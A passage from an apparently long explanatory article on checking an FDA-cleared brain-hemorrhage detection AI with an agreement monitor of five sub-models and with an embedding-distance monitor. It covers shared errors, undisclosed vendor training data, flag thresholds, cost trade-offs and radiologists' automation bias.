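and the other two pairs give two more equations, enough to solve for the three unknown error rates when all the models do better than chance. But suppose each model is really wrong on 10% of scans, and each pair shares half its errors because some scans are more difficult than others. Every pair then disagrees on 10% of scans, and the equations give an error rate of 5.3% for each model, about half the true figure.

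## What undisclosed training data changes

An agreement monitor needs only the vendor's answer on each scan, so a hospital can build one without the vendor's training data. Stanford Medicine rightly presents this as a crucial feature of the EMM. But the monitor and the vendor's detector may still make mistakes on the same scans. If both learned from the same scans, the monitor would run and report agreement levels as usual, but it would probably miss more of the detector's errors. Nobody can judge this risk in advance without knowing what the detector learned from.

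### The RSNA dataset and the cleared detector

The EMM's sub-models were trained on the RSNA's 2019 dataset. Fang and colleagues write that they did not know whether the vendor of the FDA-cleared detector had also used it.

The non-commercial license makes this less likely, since a company that follows the RSNA's terms isn't allowed to train a product on the scans. But the license is weak protection, because a hospital can't see whether a vendor complied, and the three hospitals that supplied the scans could have separately licensed some of them to a company.

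The test with the open-source detector avoided the problem because the detector and the sub-models were trained on different halves of the dataset. The monitor still found errors, so it doesn't depend on being trained on the same scans as the model it checks. But both halves came from the same hospitals and had the same annotators. According to *Accurate and Efficient Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection and Subtype Classification*, the annotators didn't know the patient's age, medical history or earlier scans. If that led them to misjudge a certain kind of faint bright patch, both halves would contain the same mistake.

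The experiment also never trained the detector and the sub-models on the same half of the data, so it can't show how many more errors they would share in that case. A vendor's model trained on entirely separate data might share fewer errors with the EMM than the retrained detector did, and one trained on the RSNA scans might share more.

### How separately built models come to share errors

Some scans are difficult for almost any model, so two models will share some errors even if their training had nothing in common. They will probably share more if their developers used the same pretrained weights, scans, labeling rules or scanners, or if the same rare cases were missing from their data.

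The EMM's sub-models all started from ImageNet weights, and a vendor may well have started from the same ones, since they are free to download. In *Different Models, Shared Failures*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much a common starting point matters in segmentation, where a network outlines a structure instead of answering yes or no. They took public pretrained networks, froze the weights, and trained a small final layer on top, four times per network with different random starts. The five tasks used colonoscopy images, eye photographs, and MRI scans of the heart and brain. For each image they calculated the Dice score, which is 1 if the network's outline matches the reference exactly and 0 if the two don't overlap, and then correlated the scores of each pair of models. The table gives the range of averages across the five tasks for 17 networks.

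| Pair of models | Correlation of Dice scores |
|---|---|
| Same pretrained network, separately trained final layers | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Different pretrained networks from one family | 0.40 to 0.75 |
| Pretrained networks from different families | 0.19 to 0.65 |

Choi and colleagues also estimated how many independent models a group is equivalent to. If the failures of M models have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ). Four models are equivalent to four independent models if ρ is 0, to 1.6 if ρ is 0.5, and to one if ρ is 1. When they counted the worst third of scores as failures, groups of four different networks were equivalent to between 1.56 independent models (for polyps) and 2.92 (for the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye).

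The EMM's developers didn't freeze the ImageNet weights, and further training can make networks more alike. When Choi and colleagues trained all the weights to outline the optic cup, the hollow inside the disc, the average correlation outside the group with a common origin rose from 0.31 to about 0.6, and the effective number of models among four networks fell from 2.4 to about 1.7. For polyps, the effective number hardly changed. A plausible explanation for the optic cup result is that networks with different starting points converged because they were learning more from the same images and labels, but the experiment wasn't designed to separate the possible causes.

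In the same study, Choi and colleagues trained ten models to outline the optic cup with nnU-Net, a program that configures segmentation networks automatically. It normally divides the training images into five parts and trains each model on four of them, so two models that leave out different parts share three quarters of their images. The scores of such models had a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.83 for models trained on the same images. Five models that each left out a different part were equivalent to only 1.26 independent models. Replacing a quarter of the images with others from the same source therefore reduced the correlation only slightly.

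Models trained on the same data don't always have strongly correlated errors. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained several kinds of models on the same 2,000 small photographs of everyday objects. Two convolutional networks had strongly correlated errors, but their errors were only weakly correlated with those of decision trees and simpler neural networks. The models were deliberately rough, and the researchers didn't compare them with models trained on other photographs. Still, the result is a reason to worry about a monitor made only of convolutional networks, because many commercial hemorrhage detectors are also convolutional networks.

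Two models can be related through their training labels even if their developers never shared a scan. Choi and colleagues compared two public organ-outlining systems, TotalSegmentator and MRSegmentator, on 60 abdominal CTs. Their scores had a correlation of 0.976, almost as high as the 0.988 between two versions of MRSegmentator. TotalSegmentator helped produce some of MRSegmentator's training labels, which may partly explain the high correlation, although both systems also use the nnU-Net design.

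For head CTs, the most obvious labeling problem is the definition of a bleed. The RSNA describes its labels as covering acute hemorrhages. If a vendor's annotators also ignored old blood, the detector and all five sub-models could answer no for a patient with a chronic hemorrhage, with 100% agreement. Switching to another public dataset might not help. For example, *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Deep Learning-Based Detectors for Intracranial Hemorrhage Subtype Localization* used BHX, a set of annotated scans from six centers in New Delhi, with chronic subdural hemorrhages excluded.

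Scanners can cause the same problem. The mammography detector that missed more cancers on Philips machines was trained mostly on images from other makes. A monitor trained on the same makes would probably do worse on Philips images too, and might agree when the detector missed a cancer.

Rare cases are a problem even for developers who collect their data separately, because every collection will have few of them. Epidural hematomas, which lie between the skull and the dura, made up one of 256 findings in a Stockholm study described below. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* reports that research algorithms found 74.9% of epidural hematomas and 90.9% of hemorrhages within the brain tissue. For commercial products, the figures were 84.5% and 94.8%. The estimates for epidural hematomas are imprecise,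 but if the difference is real, a monitor and a detector would tend to miss the same type of bleed.

### Shared errors in commercial hemorrhage detectors

*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the EMM's situation than the segmentation experiments are. In this Stockholm study, the team ran three cleared ICH detectors on 3,902 emergency head CTs from late 2022. Aidoc made one, and the other two vendors asked to remain anonymous. Two radiologists had already read each scan as part of normal care.

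The first reader, typically a resident, missed 24 of the 176 bleeds. One of the anonymous products, AI-B, missed 21 of those 24 (88%), but only 43 of the 152 that the first reader found (28%). Aidoc's detector missed 7 of the 24 (29%) and 10 of the 152 (7%). Residents don't learn from a vendor's training set, so this overlap must come largely from the difficulty of the scans, and separate training data would not remove it.

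Of the 24 bleeds that the first reader missed, Aidoc's detector found 17 and AI-B found only three. Järlevi and colleagues emphasize that people and software often make different errors and can therefore catch each other's, but AI-B's result hardly supports this. People and software may share more errors than these counts show, since a bleed missed by both radiologists and all three products was counted as a clean scan.

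False positives differed more between the products. The other anonymous product, AI-A, made 110 false marks, 85 of them on the falx (a fold of dura between the halves of the brain) or nearby veins. The other two products each made seven such mistakes. A second detector could easily expose a weakness like that.

Even so, the products seem to have shared some false positives. They had 238 in total, on at most 209 clean scans, so at least 29 must have repeated another product's error. Independent errors would have produced about five repeats. (The study's own tables cast some doubt on this calculation. The list of causes includes 31 marks on meningiomas, a type of tumor, although the team says it excluded tumors from the cohort. If the 238 include those scans and the 209 don't, the totals no longer prove any overlap.)

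Researchers have compared far more language models than ICH detectors, although findings about language models may not apply to imaging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even after the researchers accounted for models from the same company. If detectors behave similarly, replacing a weak sub-model with a better one could make the monitor's errors more like those of the product it checks.

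In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 language models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. A monitor that flagged every answer on which any other model disagreed with the best one would therefore have caught at least five sixths of the best model's errors, but it would also have flagged many correct answers.

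### Test scans that the vendor has already used

Undisclosed training data can also make a test of the monitor unreliable. Classifiers usually do better on scans they were trained on than on new ones. If a hospital tests a classifier on a public dataset that the vendor used for training, the classifier will look more accurate than it is, and some of the errors the monitor should catch won't appear.

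Suppose a detector is wrong on 10% of new scans but only 1% of the scans in its training data. On a test set of 1,000 scans that includes 400 from the training data, it makes 64 errors instead of the 100 it would make on 1,000 new scans. Suppose the monitor flags 70% of the errors and 10% of the correct answers. On 1,000 new scans, 70 of its 160 flags would be real errors (44%). On the test set that includes training data, only about 45 of 138 would be (32%). A hospital using that test set might conclude that its detector hardly needs a monitor and that this monitor performs poorly.

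If the sub-models also learned from those 400 scans, the test can make agreement look safer than it is. In this example, the detector and the monitor would both be wrong on 30 of 1,000 new scans. If they share no errors on the 400 familiar scans, the test would find only 18 shared errors.

The FDA-cleared detector found just 59.5% of the bleeds in the Stanford test set, so its vendor probably hadn't trained it on many of those scans, though a few could have been in the training data.

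Public test sets are riskier because any developer can download them. One example is CQ500, the collection of scans from New Delhi on which BHX is based. *Artificial Intelligence in Acute Neuroimaging Pathways* describes a study that used CQ500 as the external test set for head CT algorithms from the vendor Qure.ai. A hospital that tested Qure.ai's software on CQ500 would partly be repeating the vendor's own test, and later versions of the software might have been trained on those scans.

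Recent local scans avoid most of this problem. A scan taken after the vendor finished training a version can't have been in that version's training data, whatever the vendor discloses. The hospital needs to know when training ended, or at least when the version was released. It also has to check for returning patients, whose earlier scans the vendor might have obtained. Järlevi and colleagues used only one scan per patient and excluded anyone who had had a head CT in the two months before the study, which helps limit repeat patients within the hospital.

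Testing a detector can make the test set unsuitable for testing later versions. The Stockholm team sent its scans to all three vendors for analysis, and unless their agreements forbid it, the vendors could train later versions on those scans. The same could happen at any hospital that sends scans to a vendor's servers, so each new version needs a test on newer scans.

### What a hospital can do without disclosure

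The surest way to avoid training the sub-models on scans the vendor also used is to train them on the hospital's own. The vendor can't have used scans that never left the hospital. Local radiologists can also set their own rules for what counts as a bleed. The main problem is collecting enough scans with bleeds. About 7,500 of the EMM's training scans had one. The Stockholm hospital found 176 in five months, so it would need almost 18 years to collect as many, or about four and a half years for a quarter of them. An archive that goes back far enough would help, but someone would have to label it.

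Private data doesn't make difficult scans easier to classify. The Stockholm scans all came from Siemens machines, so sub-models trained on them might also do badly on scans from another make. A compromise would be to train first on public scans and then on local ones, but this brings back some of the possible overlap with the vendor's training data.

The hospital can vary the architecture and pretrained weights without new scans. Choi and colleagues' results suggest that this helps, since networks from different families generally had the least correlated scores. But when they chose the best networks from four different families for seven tasks, the four were worth fewer than two independent models in 65% of their trials. Adding networks pretrained on medical images to the original group of 11 made little difference, lowering the correlations slightly for two tasks and raising them for a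 third. The hospital also can't tell which choice would differ most from the vendor's unknown network.

The hospital can measure shared errors without knowing the vendor's data. Experts label a set of recent local scans, and the hospital counts how often the detector and the monitor are both wrong. If the detector misses 10% of bleeds and a sub-model misses 15%, both would miss 1.5% of bleeds if their misses were independent. A rate well above that shows the two tend to miss the same bleeds. The labeled set has to include scans on which all the models agree, and the hospital should count missed bleeds and false positives separately.

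Measuring the share of a detector's misses that the monitor also misses takes a long time when the detector is accurate. Aidoc's product missed only 17 bleeds in the Stockholm data. If a monitor had also missed five of them, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 10% to 56%. At the Stockholm rate, collecting 100 misses would take almost two and a half years, during which the vendor might release several updates. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), which proposes a similar audit for clinicians and language models, warns that repeating the audit will be hardest where updates are frequent. Its authors know of no reporting standard for clinical AI that requires such figures.

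The count also doesn't show why errors coincide. To check for shared training data, a hospital could train two sub-models with the same architecture, one on the RSNA scans and one on private scans. If they were about equally accurate but the first repeated many more of the vendor's errors, the vendor may have used the RSNA dataset or a very similar one. Nobody appears to have tried this with an ICH detector, and with only a few dozen errors, the difference would have to be large to stand out from chance.

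Errors that match in detail would be a more unusual clue. Kim and colleagues found two language models from different companies that gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection. This comparison is useless for two yes-or-no detectors, which always give the same answer when both are wrong. But some products also mark suspicious slices, and a hospital could check whether its sub-models respond to the same slices on false positives. Choi and colleagues found that models built on the same pretrained network also tended to make errors in the same parts of an image. Repeated marks on places with nothing unusual to see would be more suspicious than marks on an obvious speck of calcium, which would prove little.

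Finally, the hospital can ask the vendor a yes-or-no question about named datasets, such as "Did you use the RSNA 2019 hemorrhage dataset or CQ500 to train, adjust or test this version, or any model that it started from?" A vendor that won't describe its training data might still answer this. General descriptions don't help much. Järlevi and colleagues describe the training data of all three products as de-identified CTs from multiple institutions, annotated by radiologists, and the RSNA dataset fits that description too.

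If the vendor says it trained on these datasets, the hospital should test on other scans and preferably train its sub-models on other data. A true denial rules out those datasets, but the vendor may still have obtained scans from the hospitals that supplied them in some other way, or used similar labeling rules. A denial is weaker evidence for the RSNA dataset, because a vendor that had trained a commercial product on those scans would have to admit to breaking the license. The hospital can reduce that problem somewhat by writing the vendor's answer into the contract and requiring a new answer with every update.

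## From agreement level to the radiologist's next step

A radiologist can't tell what to do from an agreement level of 40%. Fang and colleagues therefore sort the primary model's answers into three groups, based on whether she can be more confident in them than usual, about as confident, or less confident. Carey describes the display as green, yellow or red.

| Group | Primary model answers "yes" | Primary model answers "no" |
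|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence (green) | 100% agreement | 100% agreement |
| Similar confidence (yellow) | 60% or 80% | 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% |
| Decreased confidence (red) | 0%, 20% or 40% | 0% |

Only a red answer counts as a flag. In that case, Fang and colleagues suggest that the radiologist set the software's answer aside and read the scan conventionally. In their policy brief, they also mention seeking a second opinion, which takes up another doctor's time.

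### Why a "no" is harder to flag

The monitor marks a "yes" from the primary model red when three of the five sub-models disagree with it, but marks a "no" red only when all five disagree. Fang and colleagues chose these thresholds so that the primary model's accuracy would be significantly higher than usual in the green group and significantly lower in the red group. They don't discuss the asymmetry directly, but the Stanford counts suggest a reason. For 45% of the primary model's correct "no" answers, at least one sub-model disagreed, compared with 19% of its correct "yes" answers. One or two sub-models often report blood in a clean scan, so their disagreement is weak evidence of a missed bleed.

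The team also tried a looser rule that flagged a "no" at 20% and 40% agreement as well, and it produced more false alarms. (They write that it reduced the gain in accuracy too. That can't follow from their own definition, because reviewing more answers perfectly can only correct more errors. They may mean the gain relative to the number of false alarms.)

The strict rule leaves many detectable errors unflagged. Fang and colleagues don't report how many answers turned red, but one can estimate from their accuracy figures, given below, that the monitor flagged about 100 of the 532 bleeds that the primary model missed. All five sub-models missed another 117. One to four sub-models detected the remaining 315 or so, but the radiologist would see only a yellow light for these.

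On the full test set, the thresholds flag about 6% of scans and catch about 20% of the primary model's errors. Flagging every disagreement would flag 45% of scans and catch 77% of the errors.

Fang and colleagues apparently chose and evaluated the thresholds on the same scans. A Dutch mammography study described in an RSNA press release avoided this by splitting its patients into two equal groups, choosing thresholds on one and evaluating them on the other. At Stanford, a split like that would have left only about 30 false positives in each half, so the estimates would have been rough.

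### Accuracy gains and false alarms

Fang and colleagues compared two percentages to judge whether the flags are useful. The relative accuracy gain is the percentage increase in the share of correct answers after a radiologist reviews the red cases. The false-alarm rate is how often the radiologist reviews an answer that was already right.

| Prevalence | "Yes": accuracy gain | "Yes": false-alarm rate | "No": accuracy gain | "No": false-alarm rate |
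|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

The 38% figure is a relative gain and is easy to misread. At 5% prevalence, about 46% of the primary model's "yes" answers are right, and the gain raises that to about 63%, an increase of 17 percentage points. The 63% is the share of correct answers among all scans the primary model called positive, including those the radiologist has since changed to "no". Among the scans still marked "yes" after her review, only about 55% would show a bleed.

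The figure also depends on very few cases. It corresponds to the monitor flagging about 19 of the 60 false positives in the test set. A standard confidence interval for 19 out of 60 runs from 21% to 44%, which would put the gain between about 25% and 53%.

The two percentages in each pair have different denominators, so they should not be compared directly. The gain is relative to the primary model's correct answers of one kind, such as its correct "yes" answers. The false-alarm rate appears to be a share of all scans. Fang and colleagues define it loosely, but for "yes" answers the rate falls almost exactly in proportion to prevalence. Because a correct "yes" requires a bleed, this pattern is expected if the denominator is all scans, but not if it is only the "yes" answers.

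The figures below are counts per 10,000 scans, so that the comparison is fair. They are approximate because they come from the rounded percentages above and the test-set counts.

| Prevalence | Wrong "yes" flagged | Right "yes" flagged | Wrong "no" flagged | Right "no" flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 84 | 89 | 229 | 110 |
| 15% | 98 | 45 | 115 | 130 |
| 5% | 113 | 14 | 37 | 140 |

At 5% prevalence, a red "yes" is wrong almost nine times out of ten, but a red "no" is right about four times out of five, so a radiologist should treat them very differently even though the color is the same.

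Fang and colleagues conclude that flags on "yes" answers are worthwhile at every prevalence and flags on "no" answers only at 30%. The counts support this less clearly. At 30% prevalence, flags on "yes" answers catch 84 errors for 89 false alarms. At 15%, flags on "no" answers catch 115 errors for 130 false alarms, which is nearly the same ratio. The first looks like a large net benefit and the second looks roughly break-even only because the units are mismatched.

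Flags on "no" answers would be most useful on the wards, because in the team's own survey the prevalence was near 30% among in-patients. Stanford Medicine repeats the mix-up over settings by placing the net benefit for "no" answers in emergency departments, which would benefit mainly from flags on "yes" answers. Larson told Carey that the monitor was especially helpful with false positives where prevalence is low. He gave routine outpatient imaging as the example, but by the survey's numbers Stanford's emergency department also has low prevalence.

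### A cost rule for choosing a threshold

Counting errors against false alarms treats them as equally bad, and a missed bleed is obviously worse than a few minutes of unnecessary checking. Let M be the cost of leaving an error unflagged, R the cost of a needless review, and p the probability that the primary model is wrong at a given agreement level. Not flagging costs pM on average, and flagging costs (1 − p)R. Flagging is therefore better when

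p > R / (M + R).

Suppose a department with 5% prevalence considers a missed bleed as bad as 20 needless reviews. It should flag a "no" whenever the chance of error exceeds 1/21, or 4.8%. A "no" is wrong about 21% of the time when all five sub-models disagree with it and about 2.9% of the time when one to four do, so the department should flag it only when all five disagree. Per 10,000 scans, this threshold catches 37 missed bleeds, equivalent to avoiding 740 needless reviews, and causes 140 needless reviews. Flagging every disagreement would catch 158 missed bleeds, equivalent to avoiding 3,160 needless reviews, but would cause about 4,130.

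The answer changes if a missed bleed is worth more than 33 needless reviews. It changes much sooner at 30% prevalence, where a yellow "no" is wrong about 20% of the time and the break-even point is only four reviews. Few radiologists would value a missed bleed that low, so Stanford's thresholds look too strict for a ward with many bleeds. (The 2.9% and 20% are averages over four agreement levels. A hospital should apply the rule to each level separately, since a "no" that four sub-models contradict is presumably wrong more often than one that a single sub-model contradicts.)

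M is smaller than it first appears because the radiologist reads every scan anyway. If, without prompting, she would find 90% of the bleeds the software missed, a flag can help only with the other 10%, and the break-even point at 5% prevalence rises from 33 needless reviews to about 330. R depends on what a review involves. If a red light means only that she ignores the software and reads the scan unaided, R is close to zero. If it means getting a second opinion, R is much larger.

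Results from one ICH detector with a built-in confidence score suggest how many extra reviews it takes to catch one more bleed. In *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, treating results with a confidence below 60% as suspicious gave radiologists 73 extra scans to review (2.46%) and reduced missed bleeds by three, to 16. Leaving aside the effect on positive answers, that is about 24 reviews per additional bleed caught, so a department using the 20-review figure above would narrowly decide against this cutoff.

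### How radiologists treat the software's answers

The accuracy gains are based on the assumption that radiologists would correct every flagged error. Research on how radiologists work with other imaging software gives reason to doubt that they would.

The largest body of evidence concerns pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied 117,063 scans from an American health system, taken before and after it introduced an FDA-cleared detector. A positive result moved the scan to the top of the queue and displayed a bright orange alert. Radiologists rejected about 30% of positive results in the first year but 12% by the second. They disagreed with 2% to 3% of negative results throughout.

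Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer several explanations for the drop. The radiologists may have learned that the positive answers were usually right. They may have developed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. They may also have felt uncomfortable overruling the software because they worried about liability. The diagnoses came from the radiologists' own reports, so the study can't show whether the extra agreement was justified. This matters for a monitor because, if the radiologists had become complacent, a red light on a doubtful "yes" could restore some of the lost scrutiny. But they might eventually become complacent about the monitor too, and a trial lasting a few months wouldn't reveal it.

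Individual radiologists differed widely. The median radiologist's rejection rate for positive answers fell from around 20% to zero. The rate at the 95th percentile fell from about 65% to 30% by year two, then rose to about 50% by year five. A flag might help a radiologist who accepts every positive answer, but it can hardly change the behavior of one who already rejects half of them.

Timing could also limit what a monitor achieves. For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after she had opened the scan, and the median time to a finished report was 9.1 minutes. If a flag arrived later than that, she would have to reopen a case she had already signed.

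More direct evidence on correcting errors comes from breast screening, where two readers often examine each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four radiologists the marks of a first reader, who was either another radiologist or a commercial AI product. Counting each breast separately, the second readers corrected 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%) and 193 of 394 false positives (49%). They also reversed 68 of 1,314 correct readings.

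If radiologists corrected only half of the wrong "yes" answers that the EMM flags at 5% prevalence, the 38% gain would shrink to 19%, and the share of these answers that end up right would rise from 46% to 54% instead of 63%. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the second readers in the mammography study had no indication of which first readings to doubt.

Sossavi and colleagues also found that second readers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong reading from the AI as one from a colleague, mainly because they rejected more of the AI's false positives. When the researchers disclosed who had made the first reading, the correction rate rose from 13.6% to 19.1%. But the second readers also dismissed 13 marks on real cancers. The label on a message affects what radiologists do with it, so a hospital can't assume that they would treat "three of five networks disagree" like a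 colleague's second opinion.

### What a displayed confidence level changes

Many researchers recommend showing users how confident the software is. For example, *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* proposes confidence measurements to protect against over-reliance, particularly among young pathologists. It also notes that their effect on training would need a long-term study. Fang and colleagues write in their policy brief that clinicians trust a model far less when it comes with no measure of certainty.

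Confidence displays change behavior, but the evidence that they improve diagnoses is weak. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, participants agreed less with the AI and took longer when it displayed low confidence, but their performance didn't change significantly. Performance was slightly worse when the AI displayed high confidence, perhaps because participants relied too much on a system that was right only about 80% of the time. A red light could similarly make a radiologist slower and more hesitant without making her more accurate.

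Users can also ignore the display. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which five medical experts saw a model's classifications of blood cells together with uncertainty scores. In 30 responses to wrong classifications, the experts accepted the model's answer 12 times. Some of those wrong answers had a low uncertainty score, so following the display would not have helped. The experiment was very small and used blood cells rather than CT scans, but a 40% acceptance rate for wrong answers is far from the zero that the EMM calculation assumes.

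An effect on the radiologist's confidence is harder to see. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms and then reread them with AI output. Their confidence changed in 19.2% of readings, mostly upwards, while the category they assigned changed in only 9.7%. No group read the images twice without AI, so part of the increase may come from looking again. But a green light from the monitor could plausibly also make the radiologist surer of a diagnosis without changing it, whether or not it was right.

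Patient management can change as well as the diagnosis. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which residents saw wrong risk estimates for breast findings. In 19.4% of the cases where a resident had chosen the right category, the resident still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. The equivalent for a head CT would be a radiologist correctly describing a suspicious bright patch but not calling the neurosurgeon because the display was green.

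### False reassurance when every network is wrong

Fang and colleagues are particularly concerned that when the sub-models unanimously support a wrong answer, they could give clinicians false confidence and increase the risk of misdiagnosis.

Experiments with mammograms show that radiologists miss more cancers when an AI wrongly suggests there is no cancer, even without a monitor to confirm its answer. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on a test with 60 mammograms, including 14 on which the AI gave a false negative and 14 on which it gave a false positive. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, which appears to cover the same study, reports that radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI gave a false negative. They also looked at these cancers less often and for less time, which suggests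 that they searched less carefully rather than seeing the cancers and dismissing them.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found an even larger effect. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so the figures don't transfer to daily practice. But a monitor would build trust in much the same way, because at 5% prevalence a unanimous "no" is right about 99% of the time. A radiologist could see a hundred correct ones before seeing a wrong one.

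Experience may offer some protection against automation bias. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at scans of the brain's arteries on which the AI had marked aneurysms that weren't there. Inexperienced readers called 63.3% of these scans unremarkable without the AI and only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable both times. This is more encouraging than Dratsch's result for experts, but it comes from only 30 readings per group. Even if experience does help, the first person to read a head CT at night is often a resident, who has less experience.

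False reassurance could cancel much of the monitor's benefit. In the Stanford test, for every 100 missed bleeds that got a red light, 117 got a green one. This ratio doesn't depend on prevalence, as long as the bleeds are of the same kind. Suppose a red light raises a radiologist's sensitivity from 39% back to 71% (the mammography figures), so that she finds 32 more of the 100 flagged bleeds. If a green light lowers her sensitivity on the other 117 by a further 27 percentage points, she misses 32 more of those, and the monitor has no net benefit for patients whose bleeds the software missed. Nobody has measured how much a green light adds to the reassurance from the primary model's "no". It could be much less than 27 points, especially among radiologists who already mostly ignore the software.

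Fang and colleagues have not tested the remedy they propose, training the sub-models on synthetic difficult scans. A hospital could also show only the red lights. This would remove the explicit reassurance of a green light, but a radiologist who knows that the monitor is running may take the absence of a red light as approval. It would also lose the time savings that Fang and colleagues hope for, since those depend on radiologists feeling more confident about the green cases, which make up over half of all cases.

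Another option is to show the measured error rate instead of a color. At 5% prevalence, about a third of green "yes" answers are wrong, yet many people would take a green light to mean that the answer is safe. A line such as "one in three of these is a false positive" would be harder to misread.

No published reader study appears to have tested the EMM or any other agreement monitor, so their effect on radiologists' decisions is unknown. A suitable study would have radiologists read the same kinds of scans unaided, with the primary model's answer, and with both that answer and the monitor's. It would have to report errors separately for red, yellow and green lights, because an average could hide harm in the green group. At 5% prevalence, only about 44 scans in 10,000 show a bleed that all six networks missed, so researchers would have to add such cases deliberately to have enough errors with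 a green light. Seeing that many errors in one session might make radiologists more suspicious of a green light than they would be in ordinary work, and the study would then underestimate the harm.

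## Other kinds of second model

Training five networks on thousands of labelled scans is a lot of work for a monitor that checks one kind of product. A hospital could instead use a single general-purpose network to measure how closely each scan resembles scans the detector got right. It could also buy a second detector from a competing vendor. A cheaper option, which needs no second image reader, is to have radiologists label a small sample of the detector's answers and to estimate from those labels how far to trust each kind of answer.

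### Distance from known clean scans

Camila Gonzalez, who also worked on the EMM, presented a monitor based on resemblance at the RSNA's annual meeting in December 2025. Her team doesn't appear to have published a full paper. The main public account is Carey's conference preview, *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures*.

The monitor uses a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data so that it can serve many tasks. Gonzalez and colleagues retrained an existing vision-language model, which learns from images paired with text, on their hospital's CT scans and radiology reports. Such a model turns each scan into an embedding, a list of numbers that is often several hundred long. Developers usually train it to make a scan's embedding similar to that of its own report and different from those of other patients' reports. Scans that radiologists describe in similar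 words therefore tend to have similar embeddings.

Cosine distance measures how different two embeddings a and b are:

d = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position, and |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. For example, if each scan had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would be 1 − 24/25 = 0.04 apart, and (3, 4) and (−4, 3) would be 1 apart. Doubling every number in a list doesn't change the distance, because it depends only on direction.

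The monitor measures each scan's distance from a reference group of true negatives, which are scans where the vendor's detector correctly found no bleed, and averages the distances. If the detector finds no bleed on a scan that lies far from this group, it may have missed one. To find the true negatives, the team used a language model to extract the diagnoses from the reports, and compared the results with manually curated labels.

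Because this group contains no bleeds, the distance from it should also reveal common types of bleed, unlike the distance from all of a hospital's past scans.

Averaging can cause false alarms on uncommon types of clean scan, though. If u is the new scan's embedding scaled to length 1, and m is the average of the reference embeddings after the same scaling, the mean distance is 1 − u · m. The monitor therefore compares each scan with one average clean scan. Suppose 95 of 100 reference scans show ordinary brains, five show brains with a surgical drain, and the embeddings of the two groups point at right angles. A new ordinary scan has a mean distance of 0.05. A new clean scan with a drain has a mean distance of 0.95, even though it closely matches five reference scans. Using only the nearest few reference scans would avoid this false alarm.

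### What the distance adds to the vendor's answer

The team assembled 4,648 head CTs. In the test set, the vendor's detector missed 206 of 567 bleeds, a sensitivity of 64%, and had a specificity of 83%. With a distance threshold chosen on separate validation data, the monitor found about 64 of the missed bleeds, raising sensitivity to 75%. With a looser threshold, it found about 98, raising sensitivity to 81%.

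These gains are hard to judge because Carey reports only "moderate rises in false positives", without numbers. Any monitor can raise sensitivity by flagging more scans. Flagging 31% of the detector's negative answers at random would also bring sensitivity to 75%, but specificity would fall from 83% to about 57%. Flagging enough at random to reach 81% sensitivity would lower specificity to about 43%. A moderate rise presumably means that the distance does much better than random flagging, but a hospital would need the actual figures to decide whether the extra reviews were worthwhile.

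For the same reason, the results can't be ranked against the EMM's. The vendor's detector had a much lower specificity here than in the EMM test (83% versus 96.3%), so the two teams may have tested different products or versions, or used quite different scans. Gonzalez and colleagues handled thresholds better in one respect, because they chose them on separate validation data.

A large distance means only that the scan doesn't look like a typical clean one, so a tumor or an old stroke could cause it as well as bleeding. Disagreement from an EMM sub-model is specifically about bleeding, because each sub-model was trained to recognize it. However, a distance can take any value, so a hospital can adjust the threshold more finely than it could with the EMM's six agreement levels. The hospital could also use the same embeddings for another finding by choosing a new reference group, whereas the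 EMM would need new sub-models.

The preview describes the method as a way to identify missed findings. In principle, a small distance could also cast doubt on a "yes", but there are no results for that. This is a serious gap for a department with few bleeds, where most of a detector's errors may be false positives. The method is probably also weak on faint bleeds, because a bleed that barely changes the image may barely change the embedding. The scan would then stay close to the clean ones, and the monitor would not flag it.

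### A competitor's detector as the monitor

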